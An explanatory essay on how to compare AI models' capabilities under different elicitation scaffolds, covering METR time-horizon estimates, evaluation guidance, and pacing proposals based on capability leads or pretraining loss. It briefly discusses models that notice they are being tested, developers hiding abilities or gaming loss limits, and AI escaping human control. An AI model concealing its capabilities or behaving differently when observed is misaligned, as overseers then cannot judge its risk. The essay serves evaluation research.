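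METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows why the errors that matter for a ranking can differ from those that matter for a threshold decision. The model's estimated time horizon was 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's. If a better scaffold had lengthened GPT-5's horizon by a quarter without changing the newer model's, GPT-5 would have ranked higher.

The threshold decision had more room for error. METR pessimistically projected that OpenAI's models might reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes within six months. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AI to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people, the two dangers it was considering. If better elicitation lengthened every horizon by a quarter, the projection would rise to about 17 hours and the conclusion would stand. If it lengthened them by half, the projection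 would pass 20 hours, though the models' ranking would stay the same in both cases.

Taking the best result on each task from any model is a poor way to estimate an upper bound on how well any one agent could do with better elicitation. METR calculated such a "composite" score to check that its tasks could register longer horizons, and got about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the seven faulty tasks. It warns that the figure is biased upwards because it uses the result from whichever agent was luckiest on each task. If ten agents each had an independent 30% chance of passing any given task, the composite would pass about 97% of tasks.

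A ranking can also form part of a threshold decision. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer argues that a new model is safe because it is less capable than one already judged safe. The Forum recommends applying prompting techniques consistently to both models and testing them at similar stages of development. But consistent prompting isn't enough if the new model needs different elicitation. Suppose the old model scores 50% and the new one 48% with a plain prompt, but 52% and 58% with a planning scaffold. Testing with only the plain prompt would wrongly support the argument for safety.

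Here an unequal search can be the cautious choice. If evaluators search harder for ways to elicit the new model's capabilities than the old one's, and the new model still scores lower, they have stronger evidence that it is less capable than they would after an equal search. The same inequality would be unfair in a comparison of two companies' products.

The distance from the threshold affects how much of this work is necessary. The Forum says a modest improvement may not need deeper assessment if the model is so far below a dangerous level that even a large measurement error wouldn't bring it close. Near the threshold, developers may prefer testing too many models in depth to missing a dangerous one.

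### What to publish

A full table lets readers calculate the target quantity they need. The following invented example gives results for two models on 400 held-out hacking tasks.

| | Solved | Refused | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, simple loop | 61% | 1% | 2% |
| Model A, planning scaffold (chosen) | 65% | 1% | 3% |
| Model B, simple loop | 54% | 6% | 4% |
| Model B, planning scaffold (chosen) | 72% | 2% | 14% |

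A leads by seven points in the simple loop and B leads by seven with the planning scaffold. Each lead has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the results are independent.

The last two columns show that A's lead in the simple loop is more fragile than B's lead with the planning scaffold. With the planning scaffold, A would reach at most 69% even if it passed every task that it refused or didn't finish, which is still below B's 72%. In the simple loop, B could reach 64% on the same assumption and overtake A's 61%. B also left 14% of its runs unfinished, so a larger token budget might raise its score with the planning scaffold well above 72%.

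The evaluator has to mark the chosen setting before running the held-out items, because picking the higher of each model's two final scores would bring back the selection bias on a smaller scale.

Readers also need to know how the evaluator chose the settings. NAAIMES recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings the evaluator discarded. It also recommends keeping complete logs and noting the model version, provider, prompt templates, scoring rules and exact code version. If a model's output includes a remark that it might be in a test, the evaluator should report that beside the score. For dangerous tasks, the evaluator could give the prompts and logs to a regulator or a second evaluator instead of publishing them.

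### What official guidance requires

Much of the official guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

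NAAIMES draws on the NIST draft for three principles: comparability between models, external validity (whether results hold in real use) and cost control. These can conflict when models need different elicitation. Using the same prompt for every model costs less and keeps conditions uniform, but tuning a prompt for each model is more realistic if customers will do the same. The NAAIMES guidance does not cover how to interpret the results.

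The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has stricter requirements for validity. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a comparison, internal validity would mean ruling out a fault in the test as the cause of one model's lead. External validity would mean showing that the lead holds outside the test, and reproducibility would mean that another team could find it again. An evaluator who gives every model the same badly chosen prompt could get reproducible results that lack internal and external validity.

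### Comparisons in the proposals to slow AI development

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies proposed limits on frontier development that would make comparisons between models matter far more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the whole frontier.

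Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, which is a threshold decision about one model. Amodei also suggests a waiting period before a model "with significantly greater capabilities" can help improve future models. Applying that rule requires comparing the new model with earlier ones.

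Suppose the law required a wait whenever a new model beat its predecessor by at least ten points on a test of AI research. The old model scores 60% in a simple loop and 63% with a planning scaffold, while the new one scores 66% and 78%. The new model leads by 6 points in the loop and 15 with the scaffold, so only the second comparison triggers the wait. A developer who wanted to avoid the wait would have a reason to elicit the new model badly. The law could remove much of that incentive by requiring a wait if the lead reached ten points in any permitted setting, and by letting independent evaluators add permitted settings.

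Stanton reports that Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research to improve the capabilities of future models. Because the wait applies to every model, Anthropic doesn't have to compare models to decide which are significantly better, but the wait also delays models that are hardly better at all.

Embedded evaluators would reduce the differences in access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They could use internal tools and learn from the people who trained the model. Readers might still be unable to check the evaluators' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most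 of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. METR was still able to state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. A comparison of two companies' models would need at least that much disclosure from both.

Another proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), is to compare developers by pretraining loss, which seems to avoid elicitation altogether. Developers would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the training that turns it into an assistant or agent. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity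 is e raised to the power of the loss. Measuring either requires no instructions or scaffold, and the model has no opportunity to refuse.

Losses per token are hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25 and their perplexities are about 2.7 and 3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

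The choice of text is harder to settle. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. That works for tracking one company's models over time. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. But other companies can't run their models on OpenAI's private code, and OpenAI's models may find code in OpenAI's style easier to predict. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared dataset.

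Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies could manipulate the measurement. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would give it a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They might therefore still need elicitation, training the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

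Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Kaplan also notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. In the study that fine-tuned 61 open models, a base model's ability to predict text was a good guide to its rank after equal training, but companies don't train their models equally. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Two companies could therefore stay within the same loss limit while one built a much more capable research agent, and evaluators would need to elicit both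 agents well to find out which.
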